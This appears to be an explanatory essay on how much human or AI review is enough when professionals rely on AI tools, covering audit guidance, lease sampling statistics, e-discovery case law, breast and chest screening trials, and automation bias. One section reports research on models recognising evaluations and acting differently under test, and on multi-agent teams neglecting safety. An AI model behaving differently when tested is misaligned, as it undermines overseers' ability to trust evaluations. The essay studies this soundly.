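Accountants received the FRC's guidance fairly warmly, with some reservations. *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) collects reactions from people at or close to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, found the three categories of risk a useful starting point and considered misuse particularly tricky. Staff have to learn how to operate the software and when to doubt it.

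Clark was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph". The FRC mentions it in several other places, including its advice to reviewers, but only in passing. Clark's complaint is fair, because in the board-minutes example an auditor has to notice what a confidently worded summary left out.

Clark also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, because most AI tools in audit are features added to products that firms already use. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, pointed out that smaller firms lack the teams of technology and methodology specialists that the guidance assumes.

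If testing justifies a lighter review, a firm that can't test a tool has to check more of its output, and a small practice probably has the least time to do so. A vendor's own test results may help, but the FRC notes that a firm may still need to test the tool for its particular use. Even a two-partner practice could run the tool on a few dozen jobs it has already finished by hand.

Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the accounting firm RSM UK, who was on the FRC's working group, told ICAEW that no firm will ever completely guarantee a tool's output, because the possible inputs are too varied. Some professionals have found the guidance dense, and he advises front-line auditors to focus on the two examples.

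### Tools that recognise a test

Certification relies on the assumption that a tool behaves in use as it did in the test. This is less certain if the model can distinguish testing from use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

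Some recent models also raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

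A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found recognising a test and acting on that recognition to be separate abilities. However, Anthropic's figures suggest that Mythos 5.2 does sometimes act on it. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an automated judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema complains that Anthropic does not reveal how the choices changed or by how much.

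*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. This is the reverse of the natural worry that a model behaves better when it detects a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Telling it the right purpose and telling it a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

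These studies mostly concern tests of safety and conduct, which often involve contrived situations. Extracting rents from 300 real leases in a test closely resembles ordinary work, so there is little reason to expect the tool to perform differently in live use. The risk of a difference is greater when the firm plants a hidden instruction in a lease to see whether the tool obeys it. The firm can reduce this risk by mixing test leases into live work and by comparing the error rate in testing with the rate that reviewers find later.

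### AI as a reviewer of AI

If people do not have time to read the leases again, another AI tool can do it. The FRC recommends this where appropriate. Different models have different strengths and biases, so one may catch what another missed. A model can also usefully review its own work if its instructions set different priorities for the review. The system can then use the review to improve the draft, accept or reject it, or send it to a person.

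An AI reviewer has an advantage in finding omissions because it can redo the whole job independently, which is the most revealing kind of check and normally the most expensive. A second tool could read all 2,000 leases without seeing the first tool's answers, and a lawyer could look only at the leases where the two tools disagree. An AI reviewer that sees only the finished summary is no better than a person at finding what is missing.

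A reviewing tool may make the same mistakes as the tool it checks. Say the lease tool misses ten of every 100 break clauses and the reviewing tool does too. If their errors were unrelated, they would both miss only about one clause in 100. If both tend to miss badly drafted clauses, they might both miss seven. The tools would agree on those seven, so no lawyer would look at them.

There is good evidence that AI models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap, and more so for accurate models and for models from the same developer. A firm that picks the two best models may therefore get less protection than it expects. Choosing a different type of AI may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of AI judge and found that they went wrong in the same places,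 though disagreement among the human graders may explain some of the apparent errors.

Agreement between models is weak evidence for the same reason. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, a consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to detect. In old leases, for example, "determine" often means "end". Two models that both interpret it as "decide" could miss the same break clause and give matching, coherent summaries.

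So the reviewing tool's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to its value as a reviewer. The firm needs to know how many of the lease tool's errors the reviewing tool catches. During certification, it can collect the errors the lease tool made on the test leases and count how many the reviewing tool finds. This is a much harder test than a random set of leases, most of which both tools would get right.

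Reviews between agents in a team have another weakness, less to do with spotting mistakes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had AI agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. They couldn't do both with the data they had, so they had to choose which goal to favour. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

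With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was on average 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each piece of work before a coder could finish it. They tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The reviews were also unreliable on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

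Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real data or to fix the problems they found. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole team and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any part of it.

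The experiment measured which of two conflicting goals the agents favoured, whereas a lease reviewer mostly looks for mistakes of fact, so it is not a close match for the lease sale. Every agent in a team also ran on the same Claude model, so the study did not test the FRC's suggestion of having a different model do the review. But a team of lease agents could easily have the same gap. One agent might extract the clauses correctly, another summarise them accurately and a third draft a fluent opinion, with a reviewer approving each step, while nobody compares the finished opinion with the leases. The firm should give that job to a named lawyer, who can use an AI tool to do much of the reading.

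## When checking part of the work is enough

A lawyer checking the finished opinion against the leases could save time by reading only some of them. Suppose the lawyer reads a random sample of 300 of the 2,000 leases in full and finds that the tool got every one right. At half an hour a lease, this takes 150 hours instead of 1,000. The partner then has to decide what to infer about the other 1,700.

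### What a clean sample shows

If the tool gets a share p of leases wrong, the chance that n leases picked at random are all right is (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, the lawyer will almost certainly find at least one error in 300 leases. If p is 0.1%, the lawyer will find no errors about three times in four. A sample with no errors therefore rules out high error rates but not low ones.

Statisticians commonly draw the line at the error rate that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

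p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Leases read, all correct | Hours of reading | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 150 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.3% |

The limit means that if the tool's error rate were 1% or more, the lawyer would have had at most a one-in-twenty chance of drawing such a clean sample. It doesn't mean that the error rate is 1%, or that there is a 95% chance of the rate being lower.

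The formula also assumes an endless supply of leases, whereas this sale has 2,000 and the lawyer has already read 300 of them. Suppose that K of the 2,000 are wrong. The chance that all K are among the 1,700 unread leases is

(1,700/2,000) × (1,699/1,999) × (1,698/1,998) × …, with K factors.

With 18 wrong leases, the chance of a clean sample of 300 is 5.3%, and with 19 it is 4.5%. So a clean sample still allows for about 18 wrong leases, slightly fewer than the 20 the simpler formula gives.

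Both calculations assume that the lawyer spots every error in the leases they read. If the lawyer spots only 60% of errors, a clean sample is consistent with about 31 wrong leases. If the lawyer finds one error among the 300, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

### Whether the opinion can bear 18 wrong leases

Checking part of the work is probably enough for the total rent. Even if the tool recorded no rent for 18 average leases, the total would be out by only 0.9%.

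One wrong lease is enough to make the sentence "The leases contain no unusual rights for tenants" false. To be 95% sure that no lease is wrong, the lawyer would have to read 1,900 of them and find no errors. To be equally sure that at most four are wrong, the lawyer would have to read about 900 and find no errors. Sampling can support a claim about how common a problem is, but it takes far more reading to support a claim that there are no problems at all.

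The partner could change the sentence in the opinion to say that the firm read the 200 leases with the highest rents and a random 300 of the rest, and found no unusual rights in them. The bank can then decide whether that is enough for the loan, and ask the firm to read more if it isn't. If the 200 largest leases bring in most of the rent, reading all of them also protects the bank from a surprise in the leases where it could lose the most money.

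### What a check is worth

A simple cost rule can help with the choice of how many leases to read, and which ones. Checking an item pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the tool's entry is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a missed break clause costs the bank £50,000, a reviewer catches 60% of errors, and each check takes half an hour of the reviewer's time, which costs £80. If the tool gets 1% of leases wrong, each check saves 0.01 × 0.6 × £50,000 = £300 on average, well above its cost. If the tool gets 0.2% wrong, each check saves £60 on average, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is about 0.27%, or one lease in 375.

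If a sample of 300 leases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be above or below the break-even rate of 0.27%. To show by sampling alone that the rate is below break-even, the firm would need about 1,100 clean checks, more than half the job. Most of the evidence for leaving leases unread therefore has to come from other sources, such as the tests before certification or clean checks on earlier sales of similar leases.

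The rule is more useful for choosing which leases to read. At an error rate of 0.2%, a check on a department store's lease, where a missed clause could cost £2 million, is worth £2,400. A check on a kiosk's lease, where the loss might be £5,000, is worth £6. The tool is equally accurate on both leases, but only the first check is worth half an hour of someone's time. The FRC's contract-selection tool works similarly, sending only the high-scoring contracts to an auditor.

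Firms can easily set L too low. If a firm counts only the damages it might have to pay, it leaves out any of the bank's losses above a liability cap and the losses of people who never see the opinion. A hospital that counted only its legal bills would check far too few scans. The formula also leaves out the errors reviewers introduce when they "correct" an entry that was right. But it understates the value of the first few checks, because finding one error can lead the firm to find the same mistake in forty other leases.

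Some duties apply whatever the cost, such as English lawyers' duty to verify AI research. A lawyer who cites a fake case can't defend the citation by showing that checking it would have cost more than it was likely to save. The cost rule applies only to checks that the law leaves to the signer's judgement.

### How courts came to accept unread documents

In a lawsuit, each side may have to search its own records and hand over the relevant documents. Lawyers traditionally did this by reading everything. According to Bauer (2018), full human review was still considered the "gold standard" even after research found that software-assisted review could do as well or better.

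Predictive coding software, also called technology-assisted review, learns from documents that lawyers have marked as relevant or irrelevant. It then scores the rest, and the lawyers read mainly the high-scoring ones.

A magistrate judge in New York gave the first American approval in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al.* (Peck, 2012). Five women had accused an advertising group and its public relations arm, MSL, of sex discrimination. MSL had about three million electronic documents to search. Both sides accepted the software in principle but disagreed about how MSL should use it.

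MSL's lawyers first marked a random sample of 2,399 documents, the number needed to estimate a percentage in a pile of that size to within two points at 95% confidence. They added documents from keyword searches and trained the software on all of these. In each of seven further rounds, they would read at least 500 more documents to see whether the software was still finding new relevant ones. Finally, they would read a random 2,399 of the documents the software had discarded, to check for highly relevant ones. MSL agreed to show the other side every document in these samples, including the irrelevant ones, except those protected by legal privilege.

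Even if the final sample found no relevant documents, by the 3/n rule up to one in every 800 discarded documents could still be relevant, which could mean more than 3,000 in this case. Peck accepted this and told the parties that "the idea is not to make this perfect". The software only had to do significantly better than the alternatives at much lower cost. According to the law firm Littler, the district judge who upheld the decision wrote that no review tool "guarantees perfection".

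Peck did reject MSL's proposal to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, a limit MSL chose because reviewing them at $5 each would cost $200,000. He said the cut-off had to depend on what the statistics showed about the documents left behind. MSL had worked out c, the cost of review, but ignored everything on the other side of the cost rule.

The main statistic is recall, the share of the relevant documents that the search finds. Lawyers can't calculate it from the found documents alone, so they estimate it by sampling the documents the search left out. The same method works on the lease tool in the earlier example, which correctly flagged 84 leases with break clauses and missed 16 among the 1,910 it did not flag. If a trainee reads a random 300 of those 1,910 and finds three missed clauses, the firm can estimate that the tool missed about 19 in total and that recall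 is about 81%. This is close to the true figure of 84%, but with so few missed clauses the estimate could easily have been further off. The trainee also has a 6% chance of finding none of the 16.

American lawyers still have to sign for the result. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who responds to a request for documents certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the response follows the rules and is not unreasonable. The plaintiffs in the MSL case relied on a stricter part of the rule, which requires a party's initial disclosures to be complete and correct, but Peck held that this was a mistake. The lawyer therefore vouches that the search was reasonable, even if it missed some documents. In a second ruling, *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale SA* (2015), Peck treated it as settled that courts would let a party use such software if it wanted to.

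England followed in 2016 with *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd* (Matthews, 2016), a dispute over tens of millions of pounds. The case involved 17.6 million files, which software cut to 3.1 million by removing duplicates. English rules required only a "reasonable search", judged by the number of documents, the complexity of the case, the cost of retrieval and the likely importance of what the search would find. A party that left out a category of documents because searching it would be unreasonable had to name that category in its disclosure statement. Matthews also observed that later steps cannot repair a defective search.

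*For the First Time, English Court Approves Use of Predictive Coding* (2016) reports that the judge found no factor of any weight against the software, which both sides had agreed to use. A few months later, another English court approved it against one party's wishes, according to Mondaq's *Acceptance of predictive coding in the UK continues to grow*. Practice Direction 57AD, which has governed disclosure in England's business courts since October 2022, requires parties to consider such software and, particularly where they have more than 50,000 documents to review, to explain a decision not to use it.

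The law firm in the lease sale could use these methods, but its position differs from MSL's. MSL's opponents could inspect the samples and had every reason to look for faults, whereas the bank sees only the opinion. MSL's lawyers also certified that their search was reasonable, while the partner has drafted a statement of fact about every lease.

### One radiologist or two

Breast screening offers much better evidence than legal document review on what happens when people check some cases less than others, because doctors later diagnose many of the cancers that screening missed. Courts seldom find out which documents the software missed.

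In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI risk score to decide which mammograms needed a second reader, so the amount of checking varied by patient even though the tool was the same.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, and the radiologists were told to display the marks only after reading the image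 themselves. Mammograms that the software failed to process received standard double reading.

The trial's final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports on interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number in each group.

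| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The interval cancers matter more for deciding whether it was safe to drop the second reader, since they include the cancers that a second reader might have caught. The AI group had 11 fewer, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers aimed to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The safer conclusion is that AI-supported reading was about as good or better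 on this measure, although Lund University's announcement of "fewer missed cancer cases" is true of the women in the trial.

The software did two jobs in the trial, choosing the number of readers and pointing to suspicious spots, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed. The radiologists also filtered heavily, recalling only 39% of the women with the very highest scores despite instructions to recall them unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Hernström and colleagues caution that they tested one vendor's software in a Swedish programme with low recall rates. In *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez (2026) adds that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

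### Scans that no radiologist reads

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial. A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested a strategy in which no radiologist reads the low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Two radiologists also read all 31,301 women's scans in the ordinary way, so the trial compared both strategies on the same women. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 64% and found 15% more cancers, but it also recalled 15% more women and did not meet the trial's criterion for limiting recalls. p × d × L does not account for those extra recalls.

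Regulators have begun to allow partial checking. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* says that Vara may now sell software in Europe that reports clearly normal mammograms on its own, subject to national guidelines. According to Vara, the system monitors its own performance at each site and returns the site to full radiologist reading if the monitoring signals go outside set limits.

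Chest X-rays are the other main candidate. They are the most common imaging examination in the world, and many are normal. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial tool for a year at five NHS hospital sites in a silent trial, in which the tool processed X-rays without affecting anyone's care. It classed 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where the tool and the radiologist's report disagreed and found 31 clinically significant misses.

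Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. But a radiologist would still read the 50,661 that the tool called abnormal, so for a hospital thinking of leaving the "normal" ones unread, the relevant rate is 31 of 12,422, or about one in 400.

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a Danish study of 1,961 patients. When set to catch at least 98% of abnormal X-rays, a commercial tool correctly cleared between a quarter and a half of the normal ones and had fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports. However, its mistakes were on average more serious. The lead researcher, Louis Plesner, thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the tool does not. A tool can therefore have a lower chance of error (p) than a person and still do more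 harm, if the harm from each error (L) is high enough.

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies in which AI sorted normal X-rays from abnormal ones. The tools caught 97.8% of abnormal X-rays in the pooled results, and the share they could clear without a radiologist ranged from 15% to 99.8%. The reviewers' conclusion that such systems are ready for clinical use seems too confident, since they rated five of the studies at high risk of bias, and the only large study under real-world conditions came from Vasilev's own group.

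None of these results covers AI tools that write a full report. RSNA describes a comparison of four generative models in which 28% to 67% of reports were acceptable and 5% to 55% contained hallucinations, depending on the model.

In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain that British hospitals can't yet leave any AI reports unchecked, because UK radiation rules require a human operator to sign off each one. A tool called Oxipit already has European approval to report normal chest X-rays on its own. They favour cautious adoption and want regulators to set a safety standard that would justify changing the rules. They also expect radiologists to find the remaining work harder, because the easy cases would be gone.

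### When sampling fails

Random samples are poor at finding rare, serious errors. One of the studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed covered just over a million X-rays in India. The tool cleared 99.8% of them, and only one in 1,000 of the cleared X-rays was abnormal. But abnormal X-rays were so rare in the study that these misses made up a third of them. A hospital that rechecked 300 cleared X-rays at random would have a 74% chance of finding no errors, and might well conclude that the tool was excellent.

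Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that a tool has cleared, as a continuing audit. At the Storey trial's rate of one significant miss in 400, radiologists would have to read about 1,200 cleared X-rays to have a 95% chance of finding even one miss. That is roughly half of what the tool cleared in a year at the average site. In the lease sale, if one lease lets the tenant buy a shopping centre at its 1985 price, a random sample of 300 leases has an 85% chance of missing it. The firm would do better to search all the leases for options to buy, and to have someone read every lease of a valuable building.

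A reviewer who samples whole files can easily miss errors that cluster. Suppose the 2,000 leases come in 100 files of 20, and the tool has misread every lease in one file because the landlord used an unusual form. A reviewer who picks 300 leases at random from all 2,000 has a 4% chance of missing all 20 errors. A reviewer who reads every lease in 15 randomly chosen files also checks 300 leases, but has an 85% chance of missing the bad file. Reviewers will be tempted to sample whole files because it is more convenient. The 3/n rule does not apply to such a sample, because the leases within a file tend to be right or wrong together.

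A sample's results also apply only to the version of the tool that did the work. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography tool, the older of which was used in MASAI. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. This is an improvement, but a hospital using MASAI's rules with the new version would send different women to a second reader. Similarly, a law firm with 1,200 clean checks over a year, only 90 of them since the vendor replaced the model, should base its upper limit for the error rate on the 90. That limit is about 3%, compared with 0.25% for all 1,200.

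Vara's monitoring is meant to catch such changes as they happen. A radiologist quoted in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* says that autonomous AI needs continuous, real-time detection of falling accuracy, which does not exist yet for chest X-rays. Vara has described its system as working in mammography, so the two claims may not conflict. But signals such as a sudden rise in high scores can show that something has changed without showing how many cancers the tool is missing.

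Escalation by risk score can also fail, because when the software confidently misses a problem, it gives the case a low score. In the comparison of the two mammography versions, more than half of the interval cancers did not get the top score from either. Under MASAI's rules, a single radiologist would have read those scans. If low-risk scans were left unread, nobody would have looked at any that scored low enough. The newer version did no better than the older one, giving the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers compared with 45.0%.

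To find confident mistakes, somebody has to check cases the tool rated safe, as MSL's lawyers did when they sampled the discarded documents. If the law firm has time to read 300 leases and a score to rank them by, it should read mostly the highest-scoring leases but draw perhaps 100 at random from the low-scoring ones, even though each of those is less likely to contain an error.

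## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The 60% catch rate in the lease examples was an assumption, and how much review is enough depends on the actual rate. Light checking of a good tool may be enough if reviewers catch nine errors in ten, but if they catch only two in ten, a firm can check every lease and still sign a wrong opinion.

Human review works only if the reviewer knows enough to recognise an error, has the time and information to find it, is willing to disagree with the tool, and makes changes that improve the work. A researcher who studied teachers checking AI grades says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that "whether human oversight actually works tends to get assumed instead of being tested". Researchers have now tested it fairly often with doctors, but much less with lawyers and accountants.

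### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to a different answer. For some years the best-known demonstration was a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Expertise helped, but not nearly enough to make review reliable. The effect may differ in size in hospitals, because software in clinical use is wrong far less often and the readings in this experiment affected no patients.

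Those radiologists saw only a suggested category, whereas a language model also gives reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors trained to question the model would notice bad reasons. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

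The doctors offered flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). If the flawed recommendations lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the loss was about 28 points per case. According to NEJM Clinician, roughly 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Consulting it was optional, and with twelve minutes per case the doctors were hardly rushed.

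Every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice, so the result doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Every doctor had also taken the course, so it may have helped somewhat, but it did not help enough.

### Citations that look right

Many professional tools now cite a source for each answer so users can check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested what doctors do with such citations. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to 46 doctors from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. For each question, the doctors first answered alone, then saw the tool's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the tool's answer and could then change their own.

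Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones, which is a good trade overall.

In 48 cases, the doctor began with the right answer and the tool was wrong. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited passages supported the tool's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

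The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked supportive, so a doctor who was already wavering may have read the passage generously. Still, none of the passages can have shown that a wrong answer was correct. Chanda and colleagues think doctors had trouble telling a passage that was on the right subject from one that proved the answer.

Lawyers could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the lease tool reports that a tenant has no right to leave early, and cites clause 14. The trainee checks the output against the lease, as the firm's procedure requires, sees that clause 14 is about ending the lease, and approves the output. The output is wrong, because clause 14 covers only the landlord's right to evict a tenant who stops paying rent, and the tenant's right to leave early is in a schedule at the back.

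### Mistakes that nobody planted

Researchers who plant errors usually plant many, since otherwise they would need thousands of cases. People who review a good tool's output encounter errors much less often.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without an AI model that made its own mistakes. The model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists' accuracy fell after they used the AI in 32 observations, and 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

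Wrong predictions misled pathologists 12 times in 5,264, or 0.2% of the time, but those 12 are a tenth of the 120 wrong predictions. The share was probably higher among pathologists who would otherwise have been right, since the rest could not be misled. Overall harm was low in large part because the model was seldom wrong. A firm that wants to know how good its reviewers are needs to measure how often they are misled when the model is wrong.

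A cardiology trial is more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a model's responses. The researchers found that overseeing cardiologists identified most hallucinations, and cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall. The hallucinations were often mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucination they all missed.

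Reviewers who check one case at a time cannot see some errors. For example, a doctor who responds to a model's alerts cannot count the cases it missed. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals installed before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had used it routinely without recognising how poorly it performed.

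### What neither the tool nor the reviewer mentions

Reviewers also seem to treat the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing is wrong. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez cites, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its cases contained an unnaturally high number of errors. But this effect is a serious problem for the lease sale, where a missed break clause is the most expensive error. A lawyer may read a lease less well after the tool has marked nothing in it than a lawyer who never had the tool.

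Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found that most severe errors in AI medical advice were omissions too. They tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real requests from general doctors to specialists. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test.

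In a randomised study, 101 American doctors each wrote plans for six cases. They had no AI for two cases, could use OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. Plans were better when doctors had access to AI. But in the chat records, GPT-5.4 often suggested something appropriate that the doctor then left out. Doctors who used it exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case on average, so most of them hardly questioned it.

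Doctors who review AI advice can therefore err by accepting bad suggestions, as the doctors in Pakistan did, or by rejecting good ones, as many of the Americans did.

### Lawyers and accountants

The evidence in law comes mostly from students. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study by four of its professors, who gave about 100 upper-level students several tasks on one client's problem. Students who used AI to pull together the legal materials did that task faster and 50% to 70% better than those who didn't. All the students then wrote a legal analysis without AI, and those who had used it earlier still did better.

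In the last task, the one most relevant to review, all the students used AI to revise their own memos. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse. Students with strong drafts were in the position of competent reviewers, and some accepted changes they should have refused.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* describes another randomised trial, in which upper-level students completed six legal tasks with newer kinds of AI tool. Such trials measure whether AI helps people do legal work. The partner in the lease sale needs to know how many errors a practising lawyer finds in a finished AI draft, and these trials don't measure that. Court cases about fake citations don't show it either, because nobody counts the fakes that lawyers catch before filing.

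Choi and Xie studied data from accountants' real work, covering hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI bookkeeping software. According to Stanford GSB, senior accountants tended to step in when the software's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was flagged as uncertain, and they gained less from using the software. The comparison is not an experiment, and seniors and juniors may handle different transactions. But it suggests a weakness in escalation, since a person may approve a doubtful case unchanged even after the tool correctly refers it.

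Audit researchers have also found that some experienced auditors make the opposite mistake and give AI-supported advice too little weight. Researchers writing for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) think these auditors may be protecting themselves, because they take the advice as a sign that their expertise is becoming obsolete. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors are less likely to follow up red flags from data tests they did not help to develop. This is a problem for large firms, where a central team builds the tools and everyone else uses them. An auditor who disagrees with a tool by ignoring a correct red flag is not providing good oversight.

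### When the tool is better than its reviewer

A reviewer can spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones. As in the cost rule for checks, p is the tool's error rate and d is the reviewer's catch rate. If f is the share of right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones, review raises accuracy only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f

Suppose the tool gets 40 of the 2,000 leases wrong, and the reviewer corrects 60% of them, or 24. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 2% of the 1,960 correct entries, that adds 39 new errors, and the table goes to the partner with 55 errors instead of 40. This review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about 1.2% of the correct entries, and that limit falls as the tool improves.

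The dermatology study shows the effect in real decisions. The tool was right and the doctor initially wrong in 171 cases, and the reverse was true in 48. When doctors did not adopt the tool's answer in these cases, they ended up wrong 61 times and right 31 times. If every doctor had copied the tool, accuracy would have been about 87.5%, five percentage points higher than they achieved using their own judgement.

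*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

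Later trials have improved on that result, which suggests that the gap depends partly on how doctors and AI work together. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same written cases with a GPT-4 system that compared its own analysis with the doctor's and criticised both. Doctors scored 82% to 85% with the system and 75% without it. The system alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than the assisted doctors' scores. However, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of doctors working with language models and found that doctors and models together did not always outperform the model alone.

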